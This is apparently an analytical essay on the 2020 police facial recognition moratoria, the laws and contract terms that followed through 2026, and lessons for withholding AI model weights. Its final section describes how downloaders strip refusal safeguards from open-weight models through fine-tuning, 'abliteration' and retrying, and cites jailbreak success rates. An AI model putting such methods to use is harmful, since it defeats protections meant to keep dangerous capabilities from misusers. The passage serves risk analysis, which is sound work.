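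To estimate leakage, researchers would first need a list of the police agencies that were using or negotiating for the three companies' products in early June 2020. They could then check purchase records to see which of those agencies bought a replacement, and when. To allow for growth that would have happened anyway, they would compare these agencies with similar ones that had never dealt with the three companies. If the agencies on the list were no more likely than the others to sign with a new vendor, there was little leakage.

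Purchase records omit free trials and searches that one agency runs for another, so researchers would also need logs of how many searches each agency ran before and after June 2020. Clearview evidently keeps such logs, since BuzzFeed News obtained some. The best evidence about Microsoft's future sales would be its internal sales forecasts and the bids that police received for new systems before and after it withdrew. The most useful document would be Amazon's list of police customers, which Jimmy Gomez had been requesting since 2018.

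## The legislation the companies asked for, 2019 to 2026

Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to pass rules on police facial recognition, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a national law was in place. Congress has not passed one, though states and cities have passed dozens of their own laws. Most of these restrict what police may do with the technology but leave companies free to sell it.

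### Bills in Congress

The Justice in Policing Act, whose sponsors received IBM's letter, dealt mainly with police misconduct and covered facial recognition only in connection with officers' cameras. The version Democrats introduced on 8 June 2020 barred police body cameras from running facial recognition in real time but let officers search the footage later with a warrant, according to Nextgov's *Policing Reform Bill Would Prohibit Embedding Facial Recognition in Body Cameras* (2020).

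The bill was stricter by the time the House debated it on 25 June. The text in the Congressional Record (2020) bars facial recognition from federal officers' body and car cameras and forbids anyone to run the footage through it, even with a warrant. State and local police would have faced a much lighter rule, a ban on spending certain federal body-camera grants on facial recognition, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Summary of H.R. 7120 (As Amended by Rules Manager's Amendment)* (2020).

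The bill therefore did not restrict the most common police search, in which a detective compares a still from a shop's camera with mugshots. Washington County could have kept using Amazon's Rekognition much as before. According to LegiScan's *George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2020* (2020), the bill had 231 House sponsors, all Democrats, and it passed the House but died in the Senate after reaching the calendar on 20 July. The House passed it again in March 2021, but the Senate did not.

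The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Democrats introduced on 25 June 2020, went much further. Ayanna Pressley's office linked the bill to the technology companies' recent pledges in *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020), the bill would have barred federal agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition until Congress passed another law that named the agency and set auditing requirements. It would also have withheld certain federal police grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar restrictions, and allowed people harmed by a violation to sue.

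Both chambers sent the bill to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) records no further action. CNN had expected the bill to deal a "major blow" to NEC and Cognitec, which had kept selling to police.

The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. Pramila Jayapal's office pointed to wrongful arrests of Black men after false matches in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023). The sponsors introduced the bill again in September 2026, partly in response to the face-scanning app that immigration officers use, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). A narrower bill from February 2026 would ban the technology only at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and at Customs and Border Protection.

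Other members of Congress want to regulate police use without banning it. Jimmy Gomez, whom Rekognition falsely matched with a mugshot in 2018, is a sponsor of the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, which has been in committee since July 2025, according to LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require police forces that use facial recognition to have NIST test it every year for accuracy and bias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

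At the end of 2026, still no federal statute specifically governs police use of facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service said there was none in 2024 either, as Biometric Update reported in *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*. Obstacles include party divisions and the difficulty of defining the technology. The Service warned that a broad ban might accidentally cover unlocking a phone, while a narrow one might miss later versions of the technology.

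Without a statute, federal agencies mostly supervise themselves, and some have been slow to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2021), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives assess the risks of using other organisations' facial recognition systems. By March 2026 the bureau had not done so, and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which Microsoft had once pursued as a customer, had only partly acted on a recommendation to track which outside systems its staff used.

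### City and state rules

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Boston became the second in June 2020. By May 2021, at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had some limits on the technology, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021).

State legislatures were less willing than city councils to ban the technology outright. The trade magazine SDM reported that a Colorado House committee voted 12 to 0 against a ban on public-sector use, after state officials and police chiefs said the ban would harm public safety and make benefit fraud harder to detect. Montana's House also rejected broad restrictions. Both states now have narrower limits.

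Washington State passed its facial recognition law in March 2020, with Microsoft's support. The law requires agencies to publish an accountability report, train staff and test their systems. FedScoop described it as generally requiring a warrant except in emergencies. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower rule, under which police need a warrant or court order for uses such as continuous surveillance, real-time identification and tracking. Under that rule, a detective could compare a still photo of a shoplifter with a mugshot gallery without a warrant.

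By the end of 2024, 15 states limited police use of facial recognition, according to Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 were the first to require a warrant for police facial recognition searches generally. A year later, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The state totals probably differ because Laperruque included New Jersey, where the limit comes from a 2023 appeals court ruling that police must tell defendants when they have used facial recognition. New Jersey's legislators were still studying what other limits to set in November 2026, according to Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

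Some places have loosened their rules:

- Virginia banned most local police use in 2021 and replaced the ban a year later. Under the replacement, which Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning* described while it was still a proposal, police could use algorithms that NIST had found to be at least 98% accurate. That figure alone says little about how many false matches a search of a large gallery will produce.
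- New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020. By early 2022 its council was debating repeal, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*, and that July it voted to let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes.
- California let its ban on facial recognition in body cameras expire in January 2023.

Crime was rising in many cities when Virginia and New Orleans loosened their bans, and the New Orleans police chief had asked for more surveillance tools. Public pressure had helped produce both the bans and the companies' moratoria, but legislators could also respond to pressure to let police use the technology.

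### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest became public two weeks after the three companies' announcements. CNN reported that the ACLU called it the country's first known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's camera, and an examiner picked Williams's old driver's licence photo from the possible matches. Detroit police then showed a security contractor a six-person photo line-up that included Williams, and she chose him. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

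James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed the detectives, telling *60 Minutes* that "what failed was a horrible investigation", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. The investigation was bad, but the software had supplied the wrong man, and he looked enough like the thief to mislead the contractor too. A line-up is a poor check on a facial recognition match because the software has already selected someone who resembles the suspect.

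Williams and the ACLU sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Laperruque describes the main terms:

- Police must find other evidence against a person before putting them in a line-up on the strength of a facial recognition match.
- The line-up must use a different photo from the one the software returned.
- Officers may not tell the witness that the software produced a match.
- Officers need training in the technology's risks before they use it.
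- Police must tell defendants that they used facial recognition and give details of how they used it.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. It binds Detroit's police whichever company's software they use. The 2020 moratoria would not have helped Williams, because neither of the two algorithms in the state police's system came from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft.

Most state rules would not clearly have prevented his arrest either. The table applies the rules Laperruque found at the end of 2024 to his case.

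| Rule | States | Likely effect in Williams's case |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah | Little, because the still showed a theft and a judge would probably have approved the search |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont | Would have stopped the search if theft from a shop did not count as serious |
| Notice to the defendant | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington | Would have helped him contest the charge after his arrest |
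| Testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia | Uncertain, since vendors that do well in tests still produce false matches |
| A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington | Little, because police also had the contractor's identification |

Laperruque prefers Detroit's terms to the "sole basis" rule for this reason. He also wants every state to require warrants. He argues that this would burden police little when a photo shows someone committing a crime, but would stop them from identifying everyone at a protest. A warrant rule protects people whom police have no good reason to identify, but it does much less for someone who merely looks like a suspect.

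### Europe's limits on live identification

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has generally banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Searching for a face in a recorded image remains legal under separate rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

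### Rules for buyers and refusals by sellers

A police department can get around one company's refusal to sell by buying from another, but changing vendors does not help if the law forbids the department to use facial recognition. A rule on buyers also covers software that a department already has, and it can allow some searches and forbid others. Sellers find it harder to control how their software is used. Amazon could advise police on match thresholds, but it had no practical way of checking each search. Courts can enforce a legal rule by excluding evidence or ordering a department to change its procedures.

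A rule on buyers applies only in the city or state that passed it. Police in Austin got around their city's ban by asking a neighbouring department to run searches. Laperruque counted 35 states that still had no limits at the end of 2024. A company can stop supplying police in all 50 states on the same day, as Amazon did, without waiting for legislation. A refusal by the only supplier of a product could therefore restrict police more than a patchwork of local laws would, but Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were far from being the only suppliers of facial recognition.

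Rules on buyers also depend on somebody noticing violations. Seattle detectives apparently used Clearview AI for months in breach of a city ordinance. Defendants cannot complain that police broke the rules on facial recognition if they never learn it was used, so requirements to notify them matter even though notification does not restrict searches.

Legislators can also regulate the sellers. Washington State did this in a limited way by requiring vendors to allow testing. The European law bans the sale and use of AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet, which is how Clearview built its gallery. In the United States, 23 states had passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data by August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). Illinois has such a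 law, which led Clearview to cancel its accounts in that state.

### What the companies wanted from a law

Microsoft may have called for a national law because it sincerely wanted a rule that would bind every seller. Brad Smith had warned since 2018 that one company's refusal would send customers to less careful rivals. A company that believes this has good reason to ask for a law, even one that restricts its own sales. Microsoft's support for the Washington State law is consistent with this reading, since that law put duties on vendors, including Microsoft.

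Critics could equally see the call as lobbying for a weak law that would open the market. The Washington law's sponsor was a Microsoft employee, and Microsoft had also backed a California bill that legislators blocked in early June 2020, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020). Washington's law left police largely free to run ordinary mugshot searches, and Smith presented it as a national model. No big technology company backed the federal moratorium bill, although such companies had supported earlier federal proposals, as The Next Web noted in *Democrats and civil liberties groups back national ban on facial recognition*.

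The companies' silence on the moratorium bill is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Smith had said he wanted to get beyond a choice between "permit it or ban it", so he had no reason to support a ban. His record in Washington State is more informative, and suggests that Microsoft wanted a law that bound all its competitors and let police buy the technology. Such a law would have served both its stated principles and its business. Campaigners who opposed any police use of facial recognition would call that law weak even if Microsoft sincerely wanted it.

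Amazon is harder to judge because its announcement asked for rules on "ethical use" without saying what they should contain. Rules on use would apply mainly to police, not to Amazon. The two companies' lobbying on the Facial Recognition Act would be better evidence of what they wanted than their 2020 statements. That bill would let police keep the technology but subject it to regular outside testing, so a company that wanted strict rules short of a ban would have reason to support it.

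## What became of the three policies, 2021 to 2026

When Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end in June 2021, Congress had not passed a law on police facial recognition. Amazon could have resumed sales to police without breaking its commitment, but it did not. In 2026 Amazon and Microsoft still restricted police use in their contract terms. IBM, whose announcement had covered the most customers, signed a contract in 2023 that includes facial matching for British law enforcement.

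### Amazon's extension and its contract terms

*Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (Dastin, 2021) reported on 18 May 2021 that Amazon was extending its moratorium "until further notice". The company gave no explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The ACLU welcomed the extension but asked the federal government and the states to end police use of the technology, whichever company sold it.

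Amazon had set an end date for the moratorium in 2020, but the extension named neither a date nor an event that would end it. Amazon could resume sales or keep withholding them whether or not Congress acted.

Amazon had little reason to resume sales to police, because it had little police business to regain, as far as is known, and a return would have revived years of bad publicity. The extension of its moratorium is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon would do if it had more money at stake.

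Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes the moratorium in its service terms. The May 2026 version is narrower than the 2020 announcement in most respects.

| | Announcement, June 2020 | Service terms, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Rekognition's "face comparison feature" |
| Users | Police | "Police departments" |
| Purpose | Any | "Criminal investigations" |
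| Exception | Groups working on trafficking and missing children | Any use to identify or locate missing persons |
| End | After one year | None stated |

The change of product matters least, because face comparison covers the searches that deputies ran in Washington County, Oregon. AWS defines face comparison as detecting similarities between faces in different images and predicting how likely they are to show the same person. The definition leaves out face analysis, such as estimating someone's age, and the many Rekognition functions that don't involve faces.

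The limit to criminal investigations could matter more. As AWS now words it, the moratorium arguably doesn't cover an officer who identifies peaceful protesters without investigating a crime, or an immigration officer deciding whether to detain someone for deportation, which is usually a civil matter. There is no public evidence that anyone uses Rekognition in either way.

Amazon announced a broad suspension, then put a narrower one into its contracts about two weeks later. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms in the Wayback Machine. A copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and the words "criminal investigations" appeared in copies from 26 June onwards. Amazon has kept that wording since, and the AWS terms published in August 2025 describe the moratorium in the same words as those of May 2026.

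The same document also sets conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency must train its staff to operate the system and interpret the results.
- The agency may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a warrant, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.
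- The agency must publish a description of how it uses facial recognition and what safeguards it has.

None of these conditions sets a match threshold, although Amazon had responded to critics in 2018 and 2019 by citing the threshold it recommended to police.

Amazon's terms set conditions on a use that it has suspended, which is odd. They define a law enforcement agency as a government body that mainly investigates crimes and apprehends and prosecutes offenders. That includes city police departments, but the moratorium already bars them from using face comparison in criminal investigations. According to Amazon's 2022 proxy statement, a document for shareholders, AWS reviewed its terms in early 2020, before the moratorium, after consulting "law enforcement customers" and others. The conditions may simply have stayed in place since then, for use if Amazon lifts the moratorium. They may also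 apply to agencies that Amazon does not count as police departments, such as the FBI. AWS offers an FBI statement as an example of the disclosure it requires, which fits this reading but does not prove it.

The plural "customers" is slight evidence that Washington County was not the only agency using Rekognition before June 2020, though Amazon did not name the others or say whether they were police departments.

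### The FBI's Project Tyr

In January 2024 FedScoop found Rekognition in the Justice Department's public list of its AI systems. The FBI was using it for Project Tyr. According to Computer Weekly, the FBI planned to customise the software to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The entry did not explicitly mention facial recognition.

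Rekognition has separate functions for objects and faces, and each requires its own permission. A customer looking for guns in a video can use DetectLabels, which returns the names of objects and a confidence level for each, but no information about faces. Amazon could therefore, in principle, let the FBI search for weapons while blocking face comparison.

Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether it had restricted the FBI's access in this way, whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, and whether state or local police could use the face functions through the FBI. Amazon's spokesperson answered none of these questions directly, but repeated that the moratorium applied to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. The spokesperson said that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false" and that nothing in the Justice Department's disclosure indicated a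 violation. The FBI declined to comment.

Amazon was right that the disclosure showed no violation, because searching files for weapons does not require face comparison. But the same reply would have been accurate if the FBI had been comparing faces and Amazon did not consider the FBI a police department. Outsiders still did not know whether the moratorium covered federal law enforcement, more than three years after Amazon first declined to say.

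The government's list was also inconclusive. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* grew to 241 entries in its 2024 edition, about 16 times as many as the year before, but the department withheld some information it considered too sensitive for law enforcement reasons. Even if an entry does not mention face comparison, the agency may still use it.

### The claim about British police

Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, accused Amazon of breaking the moratorium. He sued the company in Britain under a whistleblowing law after it dismissed him, reportedly for poor performance. He alleged that AWS had sold Rekognition to British law enforcement and, indirectly, to Russia. Amazon denied both allegations.

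Biometric Update, the trade publication that ran *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, received documents from his case but had not verified them. The documents contain allegations that Britain's Police National Database had already used Amazon's facial recognition on "its entire dataset of millions of UK Police mugshots" and that police used it in body cameras.

Amazon's moratorium has no country limit, so using Rekognition this way in criminal investigations after June 2020 would have broken it. Microsoft could have made the same sale without breaking its promise, which covers only the United States.

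Biometric Update thought some of the documents' claims were too broad because they seemed to treat any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. A police force can store photos on Amazon's servers but search them with another company's algorithm. Amazon's first response did not help its case because it emphasized that the moratorium was not a legal obligation. The company later denied breaching the moratorium.

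An employment case was also a poor way to find out what British police had bought, because a tribunal could decide it without settling that question. According to Biometric Update in 2025, Forrest had to show that Amazon had treated him illegally as an employee, but did not have to prove that it had violated sanctions.

In June 2025 an appeal judge revived Forrest's unfair dismissal claim because a lower tribunal had rejected it too soon (Burbidge, 2025, *Amazon Whistleblower Gets Second Shot At Unfair Firing Claim*). Later that month he failed to have Amazon's defence struck out (Janes, 2025, *Staffer Can't Ax Amazon's Defense To Russia Tech Sale Claim*). That November a former AWS senior account manager lost a whistleblowing claim (Beaver, 2025, *Amazon Web Services Manager Loses Whistleblowing Claim*). Forrest had held the same job, but the claim may not have been his, because it concerned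 an alleged conflict of interest in Amazon's handling of another employment dispute. The allegation about British police remains unproven.

### Microsoft's terms

In 2020, Brad Smith promised that Microsoft "will not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" (quoted in Vanian) until there was a national law. Microsoft has since turned this into a rule for customers of Azure, its cloud service. They may not use its facial recognition if they are a police department in the United States, or if they allow it to be used "by or for" one. Microsoft may immediately suspend a customer that breaks the rule.

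The current rule is stricter than the promise in two ways. It forbids use as well as sale, so it rules out a free police pilot, which the promise allowed. The words "by or for" also cover an integrator that builds Microsoft's software into a product for police, or a contractor that runs searches on their behalf. AWS tells its customers that Amazon "has implemented a moratorium" but does not specify what an integrator may do.

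Smith's public promise made a national law the condition for ending the moratorium. Microsoft's rule does not mention such a law, so the contract does not bind the company to that condition. Microsoft could delete the restriction before Congress acts or keep it afterwards.

In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition. New customers had to apply immediately and describe their intended use. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose access. Under registration rules Microsoft published later, only customers who work directly with its account teams can get access to identification and verification, and the company may periodically ask them to reconfirm their details. Anyone can still use the software to detect whether a picture contains a face.

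The application process makes the ban on police easier to enforce, because Microsoft now knows something about each customer before granting access. It also makes the software harder to audit, because a researcher who wanted to repeat the ACLU's 2018 test of Rekognition on Microsoft's service would now need Microsoft's approval.

Microsoft also stopped offering general customers the features that guess a person's gender, age and emotional state. It said that researchers had raised questions about privacy and about whether facial expressions reveal emotions, and that customers could use such features to discriminate. *Gender Shades* had tested the gender classification, and Microsoft had greatly reduced its errors four years before withdrawing it.

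In May 2024, several news outlets reported that Microsoft had banned US police from using Azure OpenAI for facial recognition, a change that mostly clarified an existing rule. Azure OpenAI gives businesses access to OpenAI's language models. Quartz quoted the new rule against use "by or for" police departments, but an earlier version of the terms had already forbidden every customer to identify people from their faces with the service, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

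The 2024 update also forbade police anywhere in the world to use the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled surroundings. In April 2025 Microsoft included the same rule in a code of conduct for all its AI services. Microsoft had earlier refused to put facial recognition in a Californian agency's body cameras, and the code made that refusal a general policy. Mobile Fortify, the app used by US immigration officers, would probably have broken the code if it had run on Microsoft's software instead of NEC's.

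The code is less strict about federal agencies. It bars facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department in the United States", whereas the Azure terms refer simply to police departments. The words "state or local" leave out the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but both are still subject to the worldwide rule on mobile cameras and, like other customers, would need Microsoft's approval to identify people by their faces. The DEA could in principle apply to search a gallery with a still photo, and Microsoft would decide in private, much as Smith had indicated in June 2020.

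### IBM's Home Office contract

On 28 June 2023 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, awarded IBM a contract for its Biometrics Matcher Platform. The contract is worth £54.7 million excluding tax, according to the notice on the government's procurement website (Contracts Finder, 2023). That value covers an initial five years and a possible three-year extension, or about £6.8 million a year over all eight years.

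IBM is to build the system in stages. In the fourth stage, photo collections from the passport office and immigration programmes move onto the platform, which replaces an older system for matching passport photos. The fifth stage is "facial matching for law enforcement use-case".

IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter to Congress, in which it gave up "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Critics thought one-to-many matching violated those commitments, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK told Wilding that IBM was willing "to step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for the contract.

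IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of the letter. The letter did not mention one-to-many matching, and a platform built for a single ministry is not "general purpose" if the phrase means off-the-shelf software. Most people also understand mass surveillance to mean scanning everyone in a crowd, which is different from searching stored photos for a suspect.

IBM's other statements from 2020 are harder to reconcile with the contract. It had told reporters that it had stopped selling facial recognition to any client, without the qualifier "general purpose". Later that year it called for US export controls on the technology, with the tightest controls on one-to-many systems. Wilding quoted IBM's concern that foreign governments could use facial recognition "to suppress dissent" and infringe on minorities' rights. Police mostly need one-to-many searches, so the system IBM was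 now building for a foreign government was of the type it had warned about.

People who read in June 2020 that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business would not have expected it to sign this contract three years later. IBM could reply that it wanted to keep such systems from repressive governments, and that Britain is not one. That distinction is reasonable, but IBM's letter had not distinguished between customers.

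The contract also shows how a promise can become more expensive to keep. Withdrawing its earlier facial recognition products had cost IBM little, but the Home Office was offering millions of pounds a year for a platform on which facial matching was only part of the work. To keep to the broadest reading of its promise, IBM would have had to turn down the whole contract or persuade the ministry to hire another company for the facial matching.

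### Axon's body cameras

Axon ruled out face matching in its police body cameras in 2019 on the advice of its AI ethics board. It depended on police customers far more than IBM, Amazon or Microsoft did, so its refusal was more surprising, but it also had no working product to withdraw.

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described the force as the first in the world to do so, with up to 50 officers taking part. The system looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Most were listed because police had attached a warning to their names. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* counts 6,341 people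 with such warnings.

The trial had some safeguards. The EFF noted that officers received no alerts in the field and that police reviewed the matches afterwards. The cameras matched faces only in daylight. But UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that Axon would not disclose whose facial recognition model it was using. Without this, outsiders could not look up how the algorithm had performed in government tests.

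Facial recognition on body cameras can produce false matches even with a small gallery, because the cameras capture so many faces. Suppose each of 50 officers passes 200 people in a shift. The software then compares 10,000 faces with a gallery of 7,000 photos, which makes 70 million comparisons. Even if it wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in ten million, it produces about seven false matches per shift. Whoever reviews the matches afterwards would have to catch these errors, and if Axon later sends alerts to officers on the street, there will be much less time to catch them.

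Edmonton's police had planned to end the test in December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April. Kate Robertson, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, said it was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

Axon's change of course may affect its competitors. Motorola told reporters that it could enable facial recognition on its body cameras but had chosen not to use it for proactive identification, at least for now. Axon had recently beaten Motorola to a contract with Canada's national police. If police forces start to want cameras that recognise faces, Motorola will find it harder to keep to that choice. Microsoft's Brad Smith described this pressure in 2018 when he warned of a race to the bottom.

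### What outsiders could check

No independent body monitored any of these policies. Each company wrote and interpreted its own rules and judged whether it or its customers had broken them. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon promised to suspend or terminate access to Rekognition "if we determine a customer is violating" its terms. Microsoft lets anyone report abuse of its services, but it alone decides how to respond.

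What the public knows comes mostly from other sources. Archived web pages show when Amazon added the words "criminal investigations". Project Tyr became public through a government list and IBM's contract through a procurement notice, while Edmonton's police announced their own trial of Axon's cameras. Such sources work best for large contracts with governments that publish their spending. Amazon's policy is especially hard to check from outside because a sheriff's office can start using its cloud service for a few hundred dollars, and a purchase that small may never appear in a public notice.

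Amazon requires law enforcement agencies to publicly describe their use of facial recognition, but it leaves the content largely to each agency and does not require them to name the software. A police department could therefore satisfy the condition without revealing that it used Rekognition.

To check compliance properly, an outside auditor would need to see the company's list of government customers and the logs of which accounts had compared faces. The auditor would also have to ask integrators about police use, since an integrator's account may not show who its customers are. Jimmy Gomez had been asking Amazon for part of this information since 2018. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have given an independent auditor this access. There is no public evidence that a US police department broke the companies' rules, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding out if one had.

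## How far the case carries over to withholding model weights

Amazon's moratorium took effect in Washington County within hours, because the sheriff's searches ran on Amazon's computers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot suspend their use in this way. Deciding not to publish can therefore prevent more harm than deciding not to sell to police, but one developer that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others.

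### What publishing weights does

Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send requests over the internet, so the company can look for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them in private and pass on copies, which the developer can't take down even if it removes the original file. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights.

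People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which downloaders can change. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or use "abliteration", finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. If the developer relies on a separate filter to screen requests, they can leave it out.

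Often users don't need to go that far. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, but never worked against safeguarded versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they had an interest in this result. But AISI doesn't sell models, and safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models either.

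Further training can add abilities to a model as well as remove safeguards. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, the score for attacking hardened software rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Another organisation with enough skill and computing power might have done the same with the public weights. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to consider what others could train the model to do.

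### The two cases compared

| | Facial recognition for police | Publishing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier reverse its decision? | Yes, for a cloud service | No, once others have copies |
| Who gets the product? | Agencies the supplier can identify | Anyone, including anonymous users |
| How does harm grow? | Roughly with the number of searches | One release can equip every misuser |
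| How many suppliers are capable? | Dozens | A few at the frontier, with others months behind |
| How easily can outsiders check? | Poorly, because sales can be private | Easily for a release, poorly for the abilities of an unpublished model |

City councils, legislatures and courts can restrict police facial recognition searches whatever the vendors do, as Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams did. Nobody has similar authority over anonymous downloaders around the world. Laws against hacking apply to many of them, but the authorities would have to find them first. The developer's decision to publish is therefore close to the last chance anyone has to control who uses the model.

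Restraint is more promising for AI than for facial recognition in one respect, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If all of them withhold their weights, nobody can download an equivalent model until another developer trains and releases one.

Outsiders would also notice a broken promise to withhold weights sooner than a broken moratorium on facial recognition sales. Amazon never disclosed which police departments used Rekognition, whereas anyone can download published weights. But once the weights have been downloaded, they can't be recalled, so the useful checks are those made before release.

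### One releaser is enough

Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it anyway, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so:

chance of at least one release = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If three of the ten bind themselves not to publish, the chance that at least one of the other seven does is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. By contrast, if three of ten equally large vendors left the police market, supply would fall by 30%, provided the other seven didn't make up the lost sales.

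| Number of ten that hold back | Fall in police supply, without leakage | Chance that at least one of the rest publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 3 | 30% | 52% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 7 | 70% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Each vendor that leaves the police market removes a tenth of supply. Among AI developers, the first to promise to withhold its weights lowers the chance of a release by only about four percentage points, and the last lowers it by ten. A partial agreement therefore reduces the risk of a release by less than the share of developers who join would suggest.

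Real developers read the same test results and hear the same warnings, so they are likely to make some of the same choices. If all ten always decided alike, the chance of a release would be 10%, compared with 65% if they decided independently.

Developers also differ in how likely they are to publish their model weights, so which ones join an agreement can matter far more than how many do. Suppose three of ten developers each have a 25% chance of publishing and the other seven each have a 2% chance. The chance of at least one release is then about 63%. An agreement that stopped the three likeliest publishers would lower it to 13%, while one that stopped three of the others would lower it only to 61%.

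*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem, in which several agents all want what is best for everyone and each can take an action that affects the others. If each relies on its own judgment, the action will be taken more often than is best.

When any developer can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose publishing a model would do 1.28 units of net harm, and each developer's estimate of the effect varies around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, but among ten developers there is a 65% chance that at least one makes this mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the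 highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

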